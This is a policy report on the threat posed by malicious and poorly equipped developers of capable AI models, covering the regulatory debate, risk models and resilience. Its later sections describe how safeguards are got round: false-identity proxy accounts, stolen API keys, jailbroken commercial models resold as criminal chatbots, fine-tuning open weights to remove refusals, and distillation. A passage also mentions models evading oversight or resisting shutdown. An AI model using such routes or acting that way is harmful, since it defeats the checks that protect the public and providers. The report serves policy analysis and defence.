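# Malicious and poorly equipped developers of capable AI models: the threat model and the controls built on it

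## The argument and where it comes from

One argument for regulating artificial intelligence is based on who will get hold of it. Some people, such as criminals, terrorists and certain state agencies, will want to do harm. Others will mean no harm but will build or release a powerful model without the money, skill, security or will to make it safe. Under this argument, the law must restrain both groups if the leading companies' promises do not. Microsoft stated the argument concisely in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Proposals for licences, controls on computing power and checks on users all rely on it.

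A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and with what result. The term comes from computer security. The threat model in this report concerns highly capable models, meaning general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level of their time and can help cause serious harm in at least one field.

### Models, weights and hosted access

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values. The values start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. During training, a computer feeds the function passages of text, has it predict the next word or fragment, measures the error, and shifts the values slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After billions of pages, the function can summarise a speech or write a program, although nobody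 programmed those abilities by hand. Developers then change the model's behaviour through fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples. They use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

A model's weights are the values that training produces, stored as numbers in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model or alter it. Producing the weights is the expensive part. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer in Iowa that, according to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), had more than 285,000 processor cores and over 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. Microsoft noted that running a finished model also takes powerful hardware, but not the highly specialised installation needed to build one. So a group that cannot afford to train a highly capable model may still be able to run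 one if it gets the file.

Most people use AI models through hosted access, where the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers send text through an application or a programming interface (API) and receive an answer. Whoever runs the service can add filters, monitoring and account bans to the safeguards trained into the model. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, officially recorded in *Oversight of A.I* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told senators worried about false polling information that a single tweet might get through, but that the company could detect somebody generating such tweets in bulk.

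Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor its use or apply the safeguards built into the developer's service. They can also fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses requests. The developer cannot take the weights back. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights from the day of release.

### From a workshop in Oxford to a hearing in Washington

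The half of the argument that concerns malicious actors is older than ChatGPT. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described what criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might do with AI within about five years. Its twenty-six authors, three of them at OpenAI, built on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They counted a practice as malicious if it aimed to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

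Brundage and colleagues reasoned that AI systems do some tasks more cheaply than people and are easy to copy. New algorithms also spread fast, and other researchers often reproduced them within days or weeks. More people would therefore be able to carry out a given attack, existing attackers would do so more often, and it would become worthwhile to target victims who had not been worth the effort. A leading example was spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one person. It took skilled labour at the time, but Brundage and colleagues thought that with automation an attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

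They excluded from their scope both unintended harm and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competitors with no malicious intent, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

In an interview with ABC News in March 2023, days after the release of GPT-4, Altman warned of "other people who don't put some of the safety limits that we put on", as Mollman (2023) reported. He feared which humans would be in control of AI. In the account that Good Morning America published, he did not share the fear of an AI that plots on its own, and he called the model a tool "very much in human control".

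On 16 May 2023 Altman raised this worry before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to suppose that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might "intentionally or unintentionally" use the technology to kill everyone, and to name the rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself out into the world. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing because of the far more powerful models to come, not because of what the models of that day could do.

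Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and supplier of computing power, published its blueprint and endorsed Altman's call. Microsoft wrote that American developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but that society should not depend on "good judgment and self-restraint alone", because "not all actors are well-intentioned or well-equipped". It warned that some would use AI "as a weapon, not a tool", and that others would underestimate the safety problems. At the launch in Washington, the company's president, Brad Smith, said that "AI will require a license", GeekWire reported.

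Both companies stood to gain from licensing. GeekWire pointed out that a licensing scheme can shield established firms from newcomers, and Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, which few others could match. In October 2023 Microsoft (2023) still supported a globally coordinated licensing regime in its reply to a request from the British government, but by May 2025 Altman and Smith were urging another Senate committee to take a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this a notable shift for leaders such as Altman, and Fortune (2025) likewise contrasted his testimony with his appeal for a licensing agency two years before. These are reasons to be wary of the advocates, but they do not settle whether the argument is sound, which a reader can check without trusting either man.

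### The premises and the gap

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some actors will seek to do harm with highly capable models.
2. Other actors will fail at safety without meaning to.
3. Actors of both kinds can come to hold such models.
4. The voluntary standards of leading developers bind neither kind.

Therefore governments need binding rules.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. In the foreword to the blueprint, Smith recalled that commentators praised social media for spreading democracy during the Arab Spring, and that five years later others had turned it against democracy. This precedent is evidence that misuse is likely, but it is little help in estimating uplift, meaning how much more a hostile actor achieves with a model than with the means it already had. The size of the danger depends on uplift.

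The same document gives good evidence for the second premise. Microsoft wrote that developers had tested their models rigorously before release, yet had sometimes learned the full extent of a model's abilities only after letting users try it. A small team with no testers will presumably be surprised more often. But the admission also weakens a neat division between equipped and unequipped developers, since the firms Microsoft held up as the good example were the ones admitting they had been surprised.

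Much of the factual dispute is about the third premise. If high training costs and the leading developers' protection of their weights kept capable models within a handful of firms, hostile and careless outsiders would have no such model of their own. They could still misuse another company's service, but that is a smaller problem because the provider can monitor use and refuse requests.

The fourth premise, taken literally, is close to a truism, because a promise binds whoever made it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, went further at the 2023 hearing. He said the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us", but missions drift; OpenAI had begun by pledging to work without any need for financial return, and seven years later it depended largely on Microsoft.

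Later practice partly supports his argument. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* stems from voluntary commitments that sixteen AI developers made in May 2024. Microsoft commits to pausing work on a model if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. But it also sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them, and expects to revise the document significantly. The framework now has some outside support, since outsiders take part in some of the testing and Microsoft screens every model of its own that falls under the frontier rules of the European Union, California or New York. Even so, Microsoft can rewrite the framework, so it is bound by its own standard only as long as it chooses to be.

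People who accept all four premises can still disagree about whether the state should punish the harmful act or control the means to it beforehand. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and she saw no need for a new agency. Her approach adds less protection against a hostile user than it seems to, because fraud and sabotage are already crimes. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or an election fraud, so a regulator would struggle to separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Senator Lindsey Graham preferred to compare AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a reactor without first getting a permit.

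The argument has a gap when it comes to controlling the means. The fourth premise is that voluntary standards are inadequate because hostile and careless actors will not keep them, but those actors may also ignore a law. A law works on people who obey it and on people the authorities can find and stop, and the four premises do not cover whether these actors belong to either group.

Regulation can reach many poorly equipped developers because they have an address, investors and customers, and want to stay in business. A legal duty to test a model gives them a reason to test it but not the skill to do so, and a developer that cannot meet the standard will have to stop or move abroad. A malicious actor will not apply for a licence, so the argument needs a fifth premise to cover that case, namely that the actor depends on something a state can control.

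Microsoft warned that it was "currently trivial" to carry weights from one country to another, and concluded that enforcement had to extend to the data centres where developers train and run highly capable models. Besides data centres and the chips in them, a state might control the security around a leading developer's weights, or the accounts through which customers use a hosted model. In each case the duty falls on a law-abiding cloud company, developer or service provider, so the control doesn't depend on the malicious actor's compliance as long as that company complies.

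The fifth premise fails when a developer does not depend on a compliant supplier. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and owns enough hardware to run it needs nothing more. A foreign state with its own chips and engineers is also out of reach. Graham made this point when he told Altman that no scheme would be quite right without "the China part of it". Altman replied that some set of controls would need to apply globally, with or without a world organisation. Microsoft agreed that domestic measures would not be enough.

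### Who counts as which

A malicious actor is a person, group or state body that intends to cause unlawful or large-scale harm with a model, whether it built the model or only uses it. A poorly equipped developer has no harmful aim but lacks the money, skill, security or will to make its model safe, and it may cause the same damage.

Malicious users and malicious developers need separate treatment. A malicious user works through someone else's service, and the provider can refuse their requests, report them or ban them. A malicious developer trains a model, or alters weights it has obtained, and decides which safeguards to keep. A user can become a developer, for example when a criminal gives up on a hosted chatbot, downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it.

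A model that acts against its developer's wishes is a different danger, because no person has to intend harm. In 2023 Microsoft reported that outside testers at the Alignment Research Center had found GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude not capable enough to evade human oversight. By February 2026 Microsoft was tracking loss of control separately from the help a model might give someone building a weapon or planning a cyberattack. The remedies also differ, since checking a customer's identity may stop a criminal but does nothing about a model that resists being switched off. The dangers can overlap, however, because a developer without the means to test its model is poorly equipped to notice such behaviour.

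Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A state security service might use a model to sort intercepted messages and pick out dissidents. Its own law may permit every step, so a definition based only on unlawfulness would exclude this use, but the words "or large-scale harm" cover it when the repression is broad. Brundage and colleagues reach much the same result by judging harm from the victim's point of view, and they thought AI-aided surveillance most worrying in authoritarian states. A service that reads one suspect's mail under a warrant falls outside the definition. Espionage against a foreign country is lawful at home and criminal abroad, so whether it counts depends on whose law one applies, and no rewording of the definition will change that. In practice, a government is unlikely to refuse its own spies a licence and has no power to refuse one to another country's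 spies.

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their computers and find the weak points before a thief does. The tester is not a malicious actor, because the client has agreed and nobody means harm, but the tester's requests to a model may match a thief's word for word. Brundage and colleagues observed that programs that search software for vulnerabilities serve both attack and defence. The tester differs from the thief in having a signed contract, which a provider who sees only the conversation cannot see.

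The two definitions do not cover everyone who could cause serious harm while using a model. For example, a virologist might alter a virus to learn how it could become more dangerous. Such research is called dual-use because it is meant to protect people, but its findings could also help someone plan an attack. If she asks a hosted model for help, she is neither a malicious actor nor a developer, though an accident in her laboratory could do terrible harm. Microsoft's word "actors" is broad enough to include a well-meaning user who takes risks on behalf of others, but "poorly equipped developer" is not. She would become a poorly equipped developer if she fine-tuned an open-weight model on her laboratory's data and posted the result without safeguards, however good a virologist she is.

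The definition of "poorly equipped" includes developers that lack the will to add safeguards, because their models are as unsafe as those from a firm that knew no better. The term sounds wrong for a rich company that leaves safeguards out because they take time or annoy customers. Altman's phrase about people who do not put the limits on fits such a company exactly, but Microsoft's remark about underestimating the safety problems does not, as the company may have estimated them correctly. Free testing tools and advice can help a developer that lacks skill, but an unwilling one will change only if it loses something by carrying on. If the company learns that criminals rely on its model and does nothing, it is reckless. It is not malicious unless it wants the harm, though a court might make little of the difference.

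## Why the least careful developer matters most

The case for binding rules assumes that a few malicious or poorly equipped developers can undo the benefits of everyone else's caution. Simple probability theory shows when they can.

### The chance of at least one disaster

Suppose that n developers hold highly capable models, and that developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a disaster in a given year. For a malicious actor, pᵢ is the chance that it tries and succeeds. For a poorly equipped developer, it is the chance of an accident, or of a stranger doing harm with a model that the developer failed to protect. Developer i gets through the year without a disaster with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, meaning that one developer's disaster makes another's neither more nor less likely, multiplying these terms gives the chance that all n get through. The chance of at least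 one disaster is then:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Suppose five careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and twenty careless ones each have a 5% chance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The probability that none of the careful developers causes a disaster that year is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. For the careless ones it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The probability that no developer in either group causes one is the product, about 0.34, which leaves a 66% chance of at least one disaster.

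The total risk falls to 43% if the careless developers halve their risk, but only to 65% if the careful ones halve theirs. Even if the five careful firms closed down, the total would still be 64%.

The careless group accounts for most of the risk partly because it is so large. If there were only one careless developer beside the five careful ones, the total risk would be about 10%, and halving that developer's risk would help about as much as halving the risk of all five others. Adding developers also raises the total risk even when all of them are careful. Twenty developers at 1% each have a combined 18% chance of a disaster.

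### Why a developer might run a high risk

The formula takes each pᵢ as given. Three models from economics and philosophy give reasons why a developer with no harmful aim might still be dangerous.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied public goods, such as flood defences, which protect everybody, whoever pays for them. Under his weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, whereas economists had usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the protection everyone gets. His example was Anarchia, a low-lying island whose inhabitants each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so any extra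 height on the other dykes is wasted.

This rule discourages free riding, because an islander who skimps floods his own land too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people in the laboratory did the least free riding under the weakest-link rule. But the rule gives nobody a reason to do more than the person who does least. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied it to computer systems that depend on many programmers and administrators. In his model, each person benefits if the system works and bears a cost for every unit of effort. The person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system, and everyone else matches that person's effort. If people's costs differ, a larger group is likely to include somebody with a lower ratio than anyone in a smaller one,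 so reliability falls as the group grows.

A developer with little money or skill resembles the islander for whom dykes are expensive, but the strict weakest-link rule exaggerates the problem for AI. A careful firm's safeguards prevent its own accidents whatever its rivals do, and it has a reputation to protect, so it has reasons not to adopt the lowest standard in the industry. Varian's analysis of liability does apply to AI. He showed that making people pay for a failure regardless of fault does not generally produce the right effort in a weakest-link system. A court has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it. This supports having a legal standard of safety as well as compensation afterwards.

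Unlike the islanders, who know what a dyke is worth, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights may have little idea whether the release will do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models choices of this kind. Each of N agents can carry out an initiative alone, and each wants to do so only if it benefits everyone on balance. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, so each agent relies on an estimate that equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, each agent has some probability p of making an error large enough for the initiative to look good. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is the earlier formula with the same risk for every agent.

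Bostrom and colleagues set an initiative's true value at −1 and drew each agent's error in estimating it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the initiative beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more agents.

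Bostrom and colleagues give the historical example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have brought rabbits in, but their restraint made no difference once he had. Releasing model weights is similar, because one developer's release can undo the restraint of all the others. It is also irreversible, which Bostrom and colleagues say makes the problem worse.

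They suggest that an agent in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting, and more of it as the group grows. It could also defer to a collective decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines. Deferring to national law may not be enough, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

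Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deference. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had followed the majority of those with access. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly, a fault that the curse offset. The model also implies the opposite problem for regulation, because if any one of several authorities can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides and society loses some models that would have done good.

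Neither model includes competition, which is the source of all the risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

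Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When enmity (e) and μ both equal 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity drops to one half, the risk falls to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

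In this model, better information increases the risk. When two teams with e and μ equal to 1 learn their own skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Additional competitors can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

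In the model, every team would be perfectly careful if it had no competitors. The model therefore describes developers that lack the will to be safe, including rich ones, and is little help in understanding a small firm far behind the leaders. It also assumes that the race ends when one team wins and that nothing the losers do afterwards matters. Companies that overtake one another every few months have less to gain from any one victory but more occasions to cut corners.

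Each of the three models fits a different failing of a poorly equipped developer. A weakest-link model fits a developer that lacks money or skill, the unilateralist's curse fits one with poor judgement or too little testing to inform it, and the race model fits one that understands the danger but hurries anyway. None of them fits a malicious actor, because every agent in them would rather avoid the disaster.

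### Actors who want the harm

Varian treated hostile actors separately, as attackers who gain when a system fails and who, like defenders, have to spend resources on their efforts. If protection takes few resources relative to its benefits, and an attack takes many relative to the attacker's gains, the attacker gives up. If the balance runs the other way, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A control that makes an attack take more resources can therefore lower a malicious actor's pᵢ. This works against a fraudster who wants a profit, but it is much less reliable against someone who does not care how much he spends on the attack.

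In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if such people had an easy means of mass destruction. He imagined that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and he attributed this to luck. His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless states gain far greater powers to police individuals and to govern one another. He regarded whether this is true as an open question.

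His argument depends on what he called the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thought it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. They could do little damage with knives, but civilisation would not survive if each of them could destroy a city.

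Bostrom estimated that halving the residual, the people who would cause a catastrophe if they could, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new technology will be, so causing the catastrophe might take one person, or it might take hundreds or thousands. If the number needed could fall anywhere across several powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the residual helps only when that number lies between the residual's new size and its old one. That range is a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers and 5% of a range of six.

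Bostrom also wrote that greater caution by a single actor would do "basically nothing" against a danger that any individual could unleash. This is the strongest reason for doubting that good conduct by leading AI developers is enough, but it applies only if a model makes mass destruction easy. Bostrom set a demanding test for that. He thought a nuclear device that took five semi-skilled people a year to build might not qualify, because most cities would probably survive. A biological agent that the same team could make in a year would qualify if a single release could kill billions.

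Taken literally, the hypothesis leads to drastic remedies. To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom described a society in which everybody wears a device that films their surroundings for computers to analyse. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output. He deliberately said almost nothing about the drawbacks, which the economist Robin Hanson addressed in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. His warning has some force, because a government with total surveillance could itself become the malicious actor.

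### Where the reasoning is weaker than it looks

Many small developers build on the same open-weight model, so their risks are not independent, and a single flaw in the model can affect all of them at once. With the same 25 risks as in the example, the chance of at least one disaster in a year could be as low as 5% if the disasters always struck together, or as high as 100% if they almost never coincided. The average is 1.05 disasters a year in either case. Shared flaws therefore concentrate disasters into fewer but far worse years. They also make the original developer of the shared model more important than any small firm that adapts it.

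In the example, careless developers could also do great damage, but most of them don't have a frontier model. Suppose that only the five leading firms have models that can cause serious harm, so each has a 5% risk, while each of the twenty small developers has a 0.1% risk. The total risk is now 24%. Halving the small developers' risk lowers the total to 23%, and halving the leading firms' risk lowers it to 14%. So the least careful developer matters most only once it has a sufficiently capable model, and how quickly capabilities spread matters as much as the number of developers.

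Even a capable model may not be enough to cause the harm. A person who wants to release a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a fraudster needs somewhere to receive the money. The risk pᵢ for a malicious actor is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that the model supplies what it lacked, multiplied by the chance that everything else works. If those chances were 10%, 50% and 2%, pᵢ would be 0.1%. A supplier that checks orders for dangerous materials can lower the third chance without any change to the model. Bostrom thought such restrictions were a great way to reduce some threats, but useless when the ingredients are already everywhere. They are likely to help more against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, which may need little besides a computer and an internet connection.

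### Resilience and the time it takes

Some protections reduce every developer's pᵢ at once. Better network security, for example, helps against an attack whether the attacker used a leaked model, a licensed one or none. In the original example, a defence that halved all 25 risks would cut the total from 66% to 41%. That is slightly better than halving the careless group's risk alone, and it would not require identifying that group.

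This is the core of the case for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They expect AI to change society over decades, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and they argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan was fairly optimistic about preparedness for catastrophe: "We have work to do but we're on track."

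A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, criticizes nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. This criticism applies especially to model weights. A rule that keeps a model secret for two years fails completely on the day somebody publishes the file, whereas a hundred hospitals with separate defences are unlikely to fail together. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling what developers build and how it spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It recommends complementing them with adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from an ability that has already spread to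 a given extent.

Brooks's criticism of the weakest-link model supports the same view. He pointed out that an islander on Anarchia can build a dyke around all of his own land, including the border with his neighbour. If two people share a square island equally, this islander has to build the equivalent of three sides instead of two, but his land will no longer flood if his neighbour is negligent. A bank or a power company can likewise protect itself without waiting for every AI developer to behave responsibly. Private protection is more expensive in total, since the two islanders would build five sides' worth of dyke separately and only four together. It also works badly against an infectious disease, which people catch from their neighbours.

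Resilience is difficult mainly because defences take time. Somebody has to find the weak points, pay for the repairs and persuade thousands of organisations to make them, while an attacker may need only one organisation that hasn't yet done so. The education technologist Stephen Downes, summarising Kapoor's argument, quotes the main objection to it, that resilience requires investment by a much wider set of actors than nonproliferation does. Some dangers may never have an adequate defence. Bostrom allowed that destruction could keep its advantage even when technology is mature, and he wanted protective technologies to come before the dangerous ones or as soon afterwards as possible.

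In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner rejects nonproliferation as a general strategy. She recommends making the most of this delay, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", and considers this approach more realistic and less authoritarian. According to the notes to her interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, a buffer is the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of an ability and the point when it becomes widely accessible.

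Her approach makes resilience and restriction less opposed. If a defence against a new kind of attack takes three years to build and the ability to carry out the attack spreads in one, a control that delays the spread by two years is valuable even if it eventually fails. The control achieves much less if nobody builds the defence in the meantime. That could well happen, because governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges. The essay attributes this reluctance to a rigid federal government in the United States, and to intervention against AI companies being easier to justify than intervention across society.

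## How malicious actors obtain a capable model

Few people who want to do harm with a highly capable model could build one. A malicious actor can open an account with a company that runs such a model, download one whose weights are public, train their own model on another model's answers, steal the weights, or pay for a full training run. These routes differ in cost, in how much ability the actor gains, and in whether the original developer can still intervene.

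### Using a hosted model under a false name

Providers of hosted models refuse some customers because of who or where they are, and ban others because of what they ask for. Anthropic, for example, doesn't serve China, Russia or Iran. Malicious actors get around the identity and location checks by using a false identity, and they sometimes avoid a ban by giving a false explanation for their requests.

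Malicious actors can get access to a capable model without much money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, describes a trade in such access. Proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then pass their customers' requests through them. Some also use stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. In one case, criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took a key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, presumably at the key owner's expense.

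The provider sees every request but may not know who sent it. Anthropic traced a grant application for research on live orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, to an account that relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had drafted the whole application in about an hour. Single conversations can also look harmless. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that promised real people, but its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

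Malicious actors can also get a model's help by lying about who they are. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reports that the Chinese hacking group APT31 posed as a security expert and had Gemini, Google's model, analyse weaknesses and plan tests against American targets. A penetration tester might make the same request, but with the client's consent. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind this activity. Another Chinese group used Gemini several days a week, but the model refused to help it create prohibited tools.

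Checks on customers can catch users whose requests pass a model's filters. Two researchers used Claude for work on toxins that could lead either to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic's biological filter is designed to keep novices away from known weapons of catastrophic potential, so it let most of this work through. The company eventually banned the accounts for getting around its regional restrictions. By then one researcher, whose stated aim was new painkillers, had developed a program for designing toxins, and a banned user keeps whatever the model has already produced.

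Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Fable has stronger safeguards than the company's older models, and Mythos is not open to the general public. This finding is some evidence that restrictions work, though Anthropic could only count the misuse it detected.

### Criminal chatbots built on public models

A criminal who doesn't want to deal with a provider can buy a chatbot advertised as made for crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined one called Xanthorox and found that it ran on jailbroken commercial models, though its sellers claimed it was an independent model. Jailbroken models are ones that a user has manipulated into ignoring their safeguards. Xanthorox also used freely available software that connects a model to outside tools. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports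 that Gemini was one of the models, and that criminals steal API keys to keep such services running.

One exposed service is not enough evidence to estimate how many others are repackaged. But repackaging makes commercial sense, since a seller who can get Gemini with a stolen key has little reason to pay for training. It also leaves the company behind the underlying model with some control, because the company still receives the buyer's requests and can read them and close the accounts. The buyer may not know this.

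### Downloading a model and fine-tuning it

An actor who wants to avoid monitoring altogether can download an open-weight model for free, rent the hardware to run it and remove its safeguards cheaply. OpenAI confirmed that safeguards can be removed from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Before the release, the company altered a version of the model so that it refused almost no dangerous requests, and this version kept its general ability.

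*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could also make such a model better at causing harm. The paper assumes an attacker who has technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a budget of millions of dollars for chips, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's training system, the researchers tried to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. The biology version could search the web, and the hacking version could also run commands on a computer.

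They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. It did very well on long written answers but remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The results were less reassuring on four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, where the model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than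 DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The model scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed an attack on any of the five simulated networks without hints. The model with extra training often managed its time badly or gave up on a promising approach too soon, weaknesses that would affect any long task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level competition problems. An attacker searching public code in private might tolerate that many failures, but on a live network they would probably expose the attacker.

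According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Both findings counted in favour of release.

Comparing a new model with other open models is reasonable for judging one release but risky as a general rule. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models to a dangerous level. They may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve, because their training data were limited and their tools simple. On the other hand, they probably overestimated the danger that gpt-oss adds, because they didn't fine-tune the three rival models for harm.

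The finding on hacking has become outdated faster than the others. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. A year later Anthropic described a group that used AI from choosing targets through to stealing data, with methods that matched Russian state espionage. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group used a hosted model, so this doesn't overturn the finding about gpt-oss, but it makes that finding a poor guide to newer open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

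OpenAI's last chance to limit misuse of gpt-oss was the decision to release it.

### Training a model on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. This takes many more resources than ordinary misuse, including many accounts, a model to train, chips and engineers. The developer keeps the resulting weights, which have part of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards.

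Anthropic says the largest campaign it has measured came from operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators wanted Claude's written-out reasoning, and Anthropic says they used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another.

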